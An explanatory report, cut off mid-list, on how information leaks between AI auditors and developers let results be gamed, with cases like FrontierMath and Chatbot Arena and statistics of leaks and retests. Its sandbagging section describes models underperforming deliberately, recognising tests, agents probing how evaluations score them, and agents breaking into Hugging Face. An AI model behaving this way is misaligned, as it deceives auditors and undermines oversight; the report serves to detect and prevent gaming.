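# Information-sharing restrictions and gaming in third-party AI audits

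## What passes between auditor and developer during an AI audit

In a third-party AI audit, an organisation independent of the developer assesses the developer's AI system or practices. The developer is the company that builds the system and usually also runs it on its own servers. The auditor gives the system questions or tasks, reads the company's records, interviews its staff, or combines these methods, and then reports what it found. The auditor holds information that the developer could use, such as the test items, the grading criteria, the choice of what to inspect, and the early scores. A developer that obtained this information in time could raise its result without improving the system, which is usually called gaming. Information-sharing restrictions exist partly to prevent gaming. The time-limited kind is the embargo, which bans passing named information to named people until the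 assessment closes.

Audits of the most capable models are new and mostly voluntary. Under the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), an outside party rigorously checks whether what a developer claims about safety and security is true, and judges the developer's systems and practices by the standards that apply to them. The auditor does this with deep but secure access to information that the public can't see. Some auditors are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and others are private research groups. In November 2026 OpenAI named four private groups (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) to examine its internal models and test its safety features, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, lists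 greater confidence in safety claims, independence of method and additional expertise as benefits to developers.

### The stages of an audit

Brundage and colleagues set out a standard audit sequence of scoping, access, evidence gathering, analysis, verification, continuous monitoring and reporting. When the auditor tests a model, evidence gathering is mostly testing, and at the end of the sequence the auditor drafts findings, the developer checks them for factual errors, and the auditor issues the report.

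**Scoping.** The two sides agree which models, risks and dates the audit will cover. Around the same time, the auditor settles its protocol. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government AI institutes), defines a protocol as the full set of operational procedures for choosing items, formatting prompts, querying the model and scoring its responses. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which the auditor writes down its questions, metrics and criteria for success before it has any results, so that it cannot change them to fit the results. This document also describes most of the test, so it matters who can read it and when.

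For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint (a saved version of the model), a "railfree" version (the name suggests its safeguards were removed), and the raw chain of thought (the unedited text of the model's intermediate reasoning). OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up the surrounding software and updated answers to a questionnaire. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers of earlier models also received some of the company's own evaluation results.

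During testing, the model normally runs on the developer's servers, so the developer receives every question the auditor asks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to view, retain or train on an evaluation's inputs and outputs without the auditor's explicit consent.

Some audits examine records instead, which the developer holds before the auditor sees them. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the July 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after flagging gaps in the data. They had little choice about flagging the gaps, but any such request also gives the developer a hint of what the auditor is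 looking for.

During analysis, the auditor grades the outputs and arrives at provisional results. Testing may not be over yet. Graders find broken items and rerun them, and Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be free to adjust the scope as new issues appear. An early score is sensitive because the developer may still have time to act on it before testing ends.

The auditor sends its draft findings to the developer, which checks them for mistakes. Brundage and colleagues propose letting the developer correct factual errors, add context the auditor missed and respond to preliminary conclusions. Its responses would be documented so that later readers can see what it objected to.

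Under the same proposal, the company's board and relevant executives receive the full audit report, other employees and relevant government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version, and the public receives a summary.

| Information | Who holds it first | When the other side normally learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Auditor | During testing, as the items reach the developer's servers |
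| Answer keys and grading criteria | Auditor | At scoping if the auditor shares its protocol, otherwise with the draft findings or never |
| Choice of samples (model versions, transcripts, records, interviewees) | Auditor, unless the developer does the choosing | When the auditor asks for them |
| Timing of the tests | Both, in outline, from scoping; the auditor alone may know the exact days | When the queries begin |
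| Transcripts of the auditor's tests | Both at once, if the developer runs the model | Immediately |
| The developer's own transcripts and records | Developer | At access, or later on request |
| Provisional results | Auditor | With the draft findings, or earlier in conversation |
| Final report | Auditor | On delivery |

The table's exception for samples applies to a real case. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI will select the staff members Apollo Research can speak with. A developer that picks the interviewees knows that part of the sample before the auditor does, so restricting what the auditor shares cannot keep it from the developer.

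### Where the close falls

The close is the stated moment after which nothing the developer does can change the result of this assessment. In the sequence above, it comes after the factual check, when the auditor has dealt with the last correction and signs off its findings, and before the report goes out. It comes later than the end of testing because the auditor may still repeat a run, accept new evidence or drop a finding after testing ends.

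For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR prepared a private report for each company, and the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and, as a courtesy, sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. It did not ask for their approval, but it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to comments. Until a company had approved the disclosure of any of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without any announcement.

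The assessment could be said to have closed on 16 March, on the day a company gave its approval, or at the last edit before publication. On a strict reading, only the last edit qualifies, because a company could withdraw after the window had ended and its comments could change the text after that. This does not mean that anyone gamed the pilot, and METR stands by its conclusions. But people in the same meeting would have interpreted a rule forbidding disclosure "until the assessment is over" differently, and the disputed weeks are when provisional results exist.

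If the close comes after the factual check, the developer sees the draft findings while the embargo is still running, so the embargo needs an exception for them. Continuous monitoring has no natural end, so each round would need its own close. Some information must stay protected even after the close. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026, and an auditor that intends to reuse a task must keep protecting it after the first report is published.

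### The routes that information takes

An embargo on an audit mainly restricts what the auditor tells the developer. Even an honest auditor can leak information. For example, an evaluator who asks the company's engineers why the model failed a particular task reveals both which task it was and that the model failed.

A serious audit requires the developer to share information with the auditor, and the developer worries that this information will leak. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list what a company may want to protect: the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture, training methods and data, the exact version in use, the way it generates answers, and the design of its safeguards. Reuters reports that developers fear embedded evaluators, auditors' staff who work inside the company,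 could carry secrets to rival laboratories. One measure under discussion is to have the laboratory's employees observe the evaluators as they work, but those employees would also see many of the auditor's secrets.

Information also passes between auditors or between developers. National AI institutes run joint tests, in which one institute may write tasks that another runs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise on AI agents in which Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing and analysis. Several organisations hold the test material in such an exercise before any model is tested on it, so it is only as secure as the least careful of them keeps it. Among developers, a company that has already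 been tested knows something about what its competitor will face next month, and employees who change jobs can take that knowledge with them. An embargo that only bars one auditor from sharing information with one developer does not cover these exchanges.

### What an embargo is not

Most audit contracts already contain secrecy clauses, which differ from an embargo in purpose and duration. These clauses usually require the auditor to keep the developer's information from outsiders, and they continue after the audit ends. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published keep information confidential for two years after disclosure, and trade secrets for as long as they remain trade secrets. An embargo protects the assessment by withholding information about it from the developer. It ends when the audit closes, because the information can no longer affect the result.

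"Embargo" has a different meaning in journalism, where a company or scientific journal sends reporters a finished document early on condition that they publish nothing before a set time. The arrangement controls publicity. The findings are already final, so the subject of the report can read them without affecting the result.

Rules on auditor independence address auditors' motives. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit and would not let payment depend on the outcome. METR goes further by accepting no compensation for its risk assessments, though its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies provide it with model access and tokens (free usage of their models). An auditor could follow all these rules and still accidentally reveal a test question to the developer. Conversely, a firm that depends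 on its client for most of its income may keep the test items secret but soften its report.

### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues use set notation to describe the conflict between developer and auditor. Iₘ is everything that the developer (which they call the model owner) knows, and Iₑ is everything that the auditor, or evaluator, knows. "Information" here includes facts, knowledge of what the other side is doing, access to models and datasets, and assurances that something is true.

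Each side has a private set, the part of its information that it wants to keep from the other. The developer's private set Pₘ is a subset of its information Iₘ, and it stays private if it has no overlap with the auditor's information Iₑ (Pₘ ∩ Iₑ = ∅). Likewise, the auditor's private set Pₑ is a subset of Iₑ and stays private if Pₑ ∩ Iₘ = ∅. Each side also has a required set, the information it may demand from the other for the evaluation. The auditor's required set Rₑ is therefore a subset of Iₘ, and the developer's required set Rₘ is a subset of Iₑ.

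A privacy problem exists if the auditor needs something that the developer wants to hide (Pₘ ∩ Rₑ is not empty) or the developer needs something that the auditor wants to hide (Pₑ ∩ Rₘ is not empty). If both are true, the problem is mutual. The paper's explanation of the first condition in words swaps the two parties, but its definitions allow only the reading given here.

Suppose an auditor has written 150 questions on laboratory work with viruses to find out whether an unreleased model would give dangerous help to a novice. The numbers are invented, but this type of test is real. OpenAI names SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test among the external benchmarks that supplement its own evaluations. The sets might look like this.

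| Set | Contents in the example |
|---|---|
| Pₘ, what the developer wants to hide | The training data, the design of the safeguards, the version of the model without safeguards |
| Rₑ, what the auditor needs | The version without safeguards, an identifier for the version under test, a way to check whether the training data contained similar questions |
| Pₑ, what the auditor wants to hide | The 150 questions, the answer key, the score that would count as dangerous, the provisional results |
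| Rₘ, what the developer needs | Assurance that the auditor asks only what the contract allows, and that it stores hazardous answers securely |

The first overlap contains the model without safeguards. The auditor needs it to measure the worst the model can do, and the developer would rather that nobody outside had it. Pₑ and Rₘ have no entry in common, because the developer needs assurance about the auditor's conduct, not the questions themselves. But the easiest way to get that assurance is to read the log of the auditor's queries, which contains all 150 questions. Bucknall and colleagues make the general point that the wish to check on evaluators can indirectly motivate watching them, and that watching can reveal the test. Whether the second overlap is empty therefore depends on how the developer gets its assurance. If someone both sides trust read the log and confirmed only that the auditor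 had kept to the contract, the questions could stay private.

The notation doesn't include time, which an embargo depends on. Provisional results need to stay in Pₑ only until the audit closes, but the questions stay there for as long as the auditor wants to reuse them on later models.

### A bad test and a leaked good one

A bad test can make an audit result misleading. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks auditors to consider construct validity, which is whether an evaluation measures what it claims to measure. If the 150 questions test recall of textbook facts, they will not show whether the model can help someone rescue a failing experiment. Results from a prompt that suits the model badly also show little about what the model could do.

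A result can also mislead when the test is good but the developer knew too much about it. Suppose the 150 questions are excellent, but the company has trained its model to refuse those 150 and very little else. The score looks reassuring, and it would have been informative if the questions had stayed secret. Outsiders will find it hard to tell the two failures apart, because in both cases the model does something in use that the audit gave no reason to expect.

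Openness about an audit's methods exposes a bad test. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says assessments increasingly need to disclose the system tested, its tools and surrounding software, the methods used to draw out its capabilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. Disclosing the questions as well, however, spoils a good test for the next model, or for the current one if the audit is still running. Bucknall and colleagues find the argument for public scrutiny of evaluators compelling, and suggest that a body that accredits evaluators could provide some of the same trust without exposing the tests. An auditor could add to that trust by publishing a dated record of who received which information, without revealing any questions.

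## How advance information is used to raise a result

A developer can game an audit by accident, for instance by collecting training data from a website where someone has posted the questions. But *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies under evaluation also have strong incentives to game audits and to influence how the results are reported.

What a developer learns in advance determines both how it games an audit and what evidence would expose the gaming. That evidence is usually a comparison between the developer's results under conditions it knew about and its results under similar conditions it didn't know about. The comparison works because a real improvement carries over to new questions, different graders and unannounced dates.

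### Known test items

A developer that has the questions and answers can add them to the training data. Training makes a model more likely to produce the text it is trained on, so a model trained several times on a question with its answer can often reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. The presence of test items in training data is called contamination. To hide contamination, a developer could paraphrase the questions first, so that a search of the training data for the exact wording would find nothing.

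On a safety test, the good result is often a refusal, so the developer can put a filter in front of the model that recognises the leaked prompts and returns a refusal. This doesn't require training the model.

To detect either tactic, the auditor can write new items to the same specification and compare the scores. The new items might be harder, so the auditor also needs a reference model that nobody suspects of exposure to the old ones. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the suspect model scores 90% on the old items and 60% on the new ones, while the reference model scores 55% and 50%. The new set seems to be about 5 points harder, which leaves 25 points of the suspect model's drop unexplained. To detect a filter, the auditor can just reword the prompts, translate them or spread a request over several messages, because a model that has really become safer will still refuse.

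Inspecting the training data also helps in judging a result. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing is less impressive if the training data contains many like it, and it may, since there is a forum thread collecting TikZ animals.

### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath is a set of original, very difficult mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email, and many people assumed that no AI company could see them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed that it scored about 25% on FrontierMath. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, included thanks to OpenAI for its support.

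A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objected that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding or access to the data until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI laboratory was paying, but had not named it.

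Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. For those 50, it would receive only the problems. Withholding only the solutions gives weaker protection than withholding both, because a developer could pay mathematicians to solve the problems, although a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days.

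Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Commenters asked for this in writing, but one of the contributors doubted that a written promise would help, because outsiders could not easily check it and developers often do not notice what they are training on. Others argued that a ban on training missed most of the problem, because a developer can run every experimental version of a model on the benchmark and keep the changes that raise the score. The benchmark problems then guide development without entering the training data. One participant quoted OpenAI as denying that it had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

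The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out set. Epoch published results for the released o3 on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the score was about 10% and that OpenAI explained it had tuned o3 for speed.

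The gap between 25% and 10% is weak evidence of gaming. A version tuned for speed could score lower for that reason alone. If OpenAI had trained the released model on the answers, its score on those problems should have stayed high no matter who ran the test. It would be more informative to compare one fixed version's score on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its score on the 50 whose solutions OpenAI lacks.

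Epoch now discloses the arrangement on its results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, but OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of the benchmark in November 2026. Epoch has also started a separate benchmark of problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. According to Epoch's *About FrontierMath*, it includes only problems whose solutions a computer can verify. Nobody has an answer key to leak, and a developer that concentrates on a known problem and solves it has made a real achievement.

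### Known grading criteria

The grader may be an answer key, a panel of people or another AI model with written instructions. A developer that knows what the grader rewards can train its model to produce it. For example, if any response that opens with a refusal is graded as safe under the instructions, the model can learn to open with a refusal and then help anyway. If the grader is a model the developer can run, the developer can use it to score millions of training outputs. A developer that knows the pass mark can also stop work on a safeguard as soon as its model reaches that mark.

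Bucknall and colleagues therefore want evaluators to be able to keep their methods and metrics private as well as their questions. A good argument for disclosure is that a company should know what standard it has to meet. Tuning to a criterion that perfectly captures the property being tested is the same as improving the system. Gaming is possible only where the criterion is imperfect, as it often is in current safety tests. It seems reasonable to publish the standard ("the model gives no useful help with building a weapon") and withhold the detailed rules the grader uses to recognise useful help.

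To check afterwards whether a higher score reflects a real improvement, the auditor can grade the same outputs again by another method. Experts who have not seen the original grading instructions could read a sample of the responses and judge whether they would help an attacker. If the model has improved, the experts should notice it too.

### Known samples and known dates

A developer that knows which version of its model the auditor will test can prepare one specially for the audit. According to Bucknall and colleagues, changes that make a system commercially useful can make it perform worse in an audit, so a developer has an incentive to provide one version for the audit and another to its customers. For a safety test, it might prepare a version that refuses any doubtful request, which would irritate customers.

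Something similar happened in April 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta submitted an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of its head-to-head results, added the publicly released version to the leaderboard, and said they were changing their policies. They called the matter a difference of interpretation and did not accuse Meta of cheating.

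Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit," according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. But he has also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have seen this happen himself.

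Auditors can check a result by putting the same questions to the version that customers use, and there are technical ways to confirm which version they are testing. If the scores match, how much the developer prepared matters little.

A company that learns which incident reports an auditor will request can also fill in missing signatures, rewrite vague entries or coach the staff who wrote them. A company honestly repairing gaps in its paperwork would normally date the repairs and make them throughout its files. An auditor can therefore compare the records it announced with unannounced ones from the same period, and check the editing history of both.

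If the developer knows only the dates of the audit, it can still tighten its safeguards until the auditor leaves, for example by lowering the threshold at which a filter blocks a request or assigning extra staff to monitoring. Volkswagen did not need test dates, because the software in its diesel cars recognised the conditions of an emissions test. An auditor can look for temporary safeguards by sending similar queries from ordinary accounts before and after the official test. Developers often change their systems, so a difference alone proves little. It is more suspicious if only the safeguards under test became weaker, and did so just after testing ended.

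### Provisional results

A developer that sees a result early learns where the auditor found a weakness, which it could not learn from the test items alone. It can then patch the weakness and ask for a retest. If the patch covers only the prompts that failed, this is the same tactic as with leaked items, and reworded prompts will expose it.

A developer that does the work properly is harder to judge. Suppose an auditor divides dangerous requests into 100 classes and has time to test 10. The model fails one, requests for help with poisons. The developer hears about it before the audit closes and fixes the whole class, so that the model now refuses every new request for help with poisons that the auditor can invent, but still answers ordinary questions about toxicology. Customers are safer than before, and it would be strange to call this cheating.

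The new score can still mislead. One failure in the 10 tested classes suggested about 10 failures across all 100. Suppose that estimate was correct. After the fix, the model fails in none of the 10 tested classes and in 9 of the 100 overall, so the measured failure rate falls from 10% to zero while the real rate falls from 10% to 9%. The developer has improved the system but, perhaps unintentionally, has made the sample useless for estimating failures in the classes the auditor did not test.

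Whether the retest is fair therefore depends on what the audit is meant to measure. If it covers only poisons, new questions about poisons are the right test and the developer deserves the better score. If it is meant to measure the model's general safety, the auditor should report the original failure and the fix separately, and draw new classes of questions before giving a new overall score.

A developer that doesn't like a provisional result can also withdraw if the terms allow it, as the terms of METR's pilot did. If the withdrawal isn't announced, the public sees only the companies that stayed. The developer can also end the contract and hire another auditor, though there can be innocent reasons for this, such as price or expertise. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A public list of every audit begun,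 with the reason for each one that ended early, would let outsiders see whether withdrawals tend to follow unfavourable provisional results.

It is currently difficult to find out how auditors were chosen and paid. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside organisations, on how fully they disclosed facts about the evaluation. On auditor selection and payment, 17 reports scored zero and none received full marks.

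### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer that can see several provisional results and publish only the best can raise its score without improving its model, because scores vary by chance and one of them will probably be lucky. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena had given a few companies this opportunity. Their data covered 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They acknowledge that many of them work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

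"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified 27 private variants from Meta on Chatbot Arena shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The researchers found them by collecting comparisons from the site and tracing anonymous models to their makers. Another 16 from Meta appeared on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. The companies did not have to publish the scores of the variants they discarded.

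The leaderboard estimates each model's skill with the Bradley–Terry model, in which model *i* beats model *j* with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ), where π is a positive number for each model's strength. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on a limited number of votes. If a company tests N variants and obtains the estimates β̂₁ to β̂_N, then the expected value of the highest is greater than the expected value of any one of them:

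E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

This holds even if all the variants are equally good, as long as there are at least two and chance affects the estimates.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, to a leaderboard without telling its operators that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

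LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that is allowed to discard the lower score benefits from noise. The experiment consists of only one pair, so it doesn't establish how large the benefit usually is.

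LMArena's reply is strongest on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their paper reports the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new visitors vote on the published model. An audit that issues one report from a fixed set of tests would have no later results to correct the gain.

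LMArena also denied favouritism. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. It believes that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help companies find their best model.

The companies also received data, because a provider that serves its model through its own interface sees every prompt visitors send it. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit of such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on equal amounts of material, varying the share that came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, where another AI model judged their answers against those of Llama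 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled while general knowledge, measured by MMLU, did not improve, which is what one would expect from gaming. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not transfer to a leaderboard with live human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two, though that figure may not hold for models trained on Arena data. MMLU is also an imperfect comparison, because a model could make a real improvement in answering visitors' questions without learning more facts. A new set of open-ended questions from people who do not use the Arena would have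 been a better test.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score permanently, including those of private variants, and setting a public limit on variants, for example three at a time. The leaderboard, now called Arena, has adopted neither. Under the policy of 30 April 2026 in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, companies may still test several unreleased variants and withdraw them. But if a company releases a model after anonymous testing, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that launches a model on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. A company cannot stop the test of a public model once it has begun. These rules address lucky scores and swapped versions more directly than they address the data Arena still shares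 with the makers of unreleased models.

### Sandbagging and test recognition

Developers benefit from a low score on some tests. For example, a developer would want its model to do badly on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. A developer could train the model to answer such questions wrongly unless the prompt contains a password, and then withhold the password from the auditor.

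A model might also sandbag without anyone at the company wanting it to. If its training data or instructions indicate that a high score will lead to restrictions or retraining, it may give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. To do this, it has to recognise the test. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as an unusually tidy set of files, an invented company or a temptation that appears too conveniently. A model that notices these clues can also behave more cautiously than it would with a customer, which has the same effect as a developer tightening its safeguards for the week of the audit.

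A model can find clues in the test itself, without a leak from the auditor. It may also look for more. METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident found that agents under test had tried to find out how the evaluation scored them. An embargo on conversations between the auditor and the company's staff cannot prevent this, but it can keep the company from learning which clues to train on.

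An auditor who suspects sandbagging can briefly train a copy of the model on a few correct answers. If the copy then does much better on other questions, the model probably had the ability already, since a few examples are rarely enough to teach a difficult subject. To check for test recognition, the auditor can make the same request in an obviously artificial setting and in one that closely resembles ordinary use, and compare the model's behaviour. Similar behaviour is reassuring only if the second setting was convincing.

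## How far a leak can move a result

An auditor that discovers a leak has to decide whether its result is still valid. That depends on what the developer learned, how many chances it had to use that information, and how close the score was to the limit.

### Leaked items and leaked failures

Let p be the model's true pass rate, meaning the share of all questions of this kind that it would answer correctly. Let c be the share of the test's items that the developer knows. If the model answers every known item correctly and does as well as before on the rest, then

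measured pass rate = c + (1 − c)p = p + c(1 − p)

A model with a true pass rate of 60% scores 68% if a fifth of the items leak and it answers all of those correctly. The same leak raises a 20% score to 36% but a 95% score only to 96%, because a strong model has few wrong answers to correct.

Safety tests more often count failures. If f is the true failure rate and the model never fails on a known item, then

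measured failure rate = f(1 − c)

Both formulas are approximations. The actual effect is smaller if the model memorises the leaked items imperfectly, and larger if training on them also helps with similar items.

Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 dangerous requests and the model wrongly helps with 20 of them, a failure rate of 2%. The model passes only if its failure rate is below 1%, so it can fail on at most 9. A developer that knows a random selection of the requests, but not which ones failed, can make the model refuse everything in the selection. If the selection is a share c of all the requests, the expected failure rate falls to 0.02(1 − c), which is below 1% only when the developer knows more than 500 requests. To get the model to pass, the developer needs the selection to include at least 11 of the 20 failed requests. The chance of that is about 41% with 501 requests and reaches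 95% at about 700.

A developer that is told which 20 requests failed needs to patch only 11 of them to pass a rerun of the same test. The model would then fail on 9 requests, or 0.9%, but would still fail on about 2% of new requests.

Item-level results can therefore be more useful to a developer than the items themselves. A developer that runs the model already has the requests in its logs, so it may lack only the list of items the model failed. It could produce that list itself if it had the grading rules.

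### The best of several tries

A developer can also benefit from chance, without knowing any items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is then

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of items. With 200 items and a true pass rate of 70%, the standard error is about 3.2 points.

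If a developer tests N equally good variants and reports only the highest score, as private testing on Chatbot Arena allowed, that score is too high on average by z × SE. Here z is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.56 for 2 variants, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. In the example, the best of 10 variants scores about 5 points too high on average, and the best of 100 about 8.

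The calculation assumes that the variants' errors are independent, which they rarely are. If all the variants are tested on the same 200 items and those items are easy, every variant's score rises, and this shared error doesn't add to the gain from picking the best one. If every pair of variants has errors with a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.5, the best of 10 is about 3.5 points too high instead of 5.

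In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in practice by using two automated methods to search for better prompts for 11 open-weight models. They tested the resulting prompts on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. On the items used to pick it, the best prompt scored about 1 to 3 points above their reference value, on average. Part of that difference may not be luck, because the reference value describes a weighted mixture of the prompts, not the single winner. Their remedy is to split the items repeatedly, choosing with one half and scoring with the other. More simply, an auditor can make the developer commit to one version before any of the auditor's items reach it.

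Retests are more dangerous when there is a pass mark. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 2% and must fail fewer than 1% of the items on a 200-item test, which allows at most one failure. It passes a single test about 9% of the time. If the developer may take 10 tests, each with fresh items, and needs to pass only one, it succeeds about 61% of the time. With 1,000 items per test, the chances fall to about 0.5% for one test and 5% for ten. An auditor that allows retests should therefore count all of them, or at least make each one larger.

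### How scores reveal a held-out set

A held-out set is meant to measure performance on material the developer has not seen. But if the developer gets a score after each attempt and uses it to adjust the next one, it gradually learns about the items. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse.

In the simplest case, the test has 200 yes/no questions, and the developer submits a list of answers and receives a score. It then changes one answer and resubmits. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the developer can learn all 200 answers from the scores alone after 201 submissions.

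*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a faster attack on machine learning competition leaderboards. The attacker submits k random lists of yes/no answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final list's accuracy exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), where n is the number of questions. On 4,000 questions, a normal approximation gives an accuracy of about 57% after 400 submissions and 71% after 4,000, though the attacker can still only guess the answers to new questions.

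An honest analyst can make the same mistake. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 attributes each and labelled them at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used half the examples for training and held out the rest. Their simulated analyst picked attributes that correlated with the labels in both halves, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and tested it on the held-out half, where it scored over 63%. Before that test, the analyst had used the held-out examples only to check which attributes looked promising, not to train the classifier.

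### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, and the analyst can access the held-out set only through it. The analyst also has a separate training set and can do anything with it.

1. The analyst submits a question that has an average between 0 and 1, such as "how often is this model correct?"
2. The algorithm calculates the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
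3. It compares the difference between them with a threshold T, to which it has added random noise.
4. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
5. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the held-out average with more noise added, draws new noise for the threshold, and deducts one from a budget B.
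6. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. The noise limits how much any single held-out item can influence the answers, so the analyst cannot tailor a model to those items.

The guarantee covers m questions, each of which may depend on the earlier answers. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true value until the analyst has overfitted B times, provided that the number of held-out items n is at least a constant multiple of

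(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

Because the number of questions, m, appears only inside logarithms, the analyst can ask an enormous number of them as long as few overfit. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to 50%.

The proof for Thresholdout requires more than 5 million held-out items to keep 100 answers within 5 points with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used much less noise in their experiment than the proof requires, and say the theoretical settings are not meant for direct use. Thresholdout is still a sensible procedure for an auditor with 1,000 items, but the proof gives no useful guarantee at that size.

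Its basic idea is easier to adopt because the proof doesn't require the first estimate to come from a training set. A developer could state the score it expects, and the auditor could confirm only that the held-out score is close. An honest developer with a good estimate would learn almost nothing about the items.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's mechanism protects a narrower quantity, the best score so far. The score is a loss, here the share of wrong answers, so lower is better. The organiser chooses a step size η, for example 0.01.

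1. The Ladder starts with no best loss.
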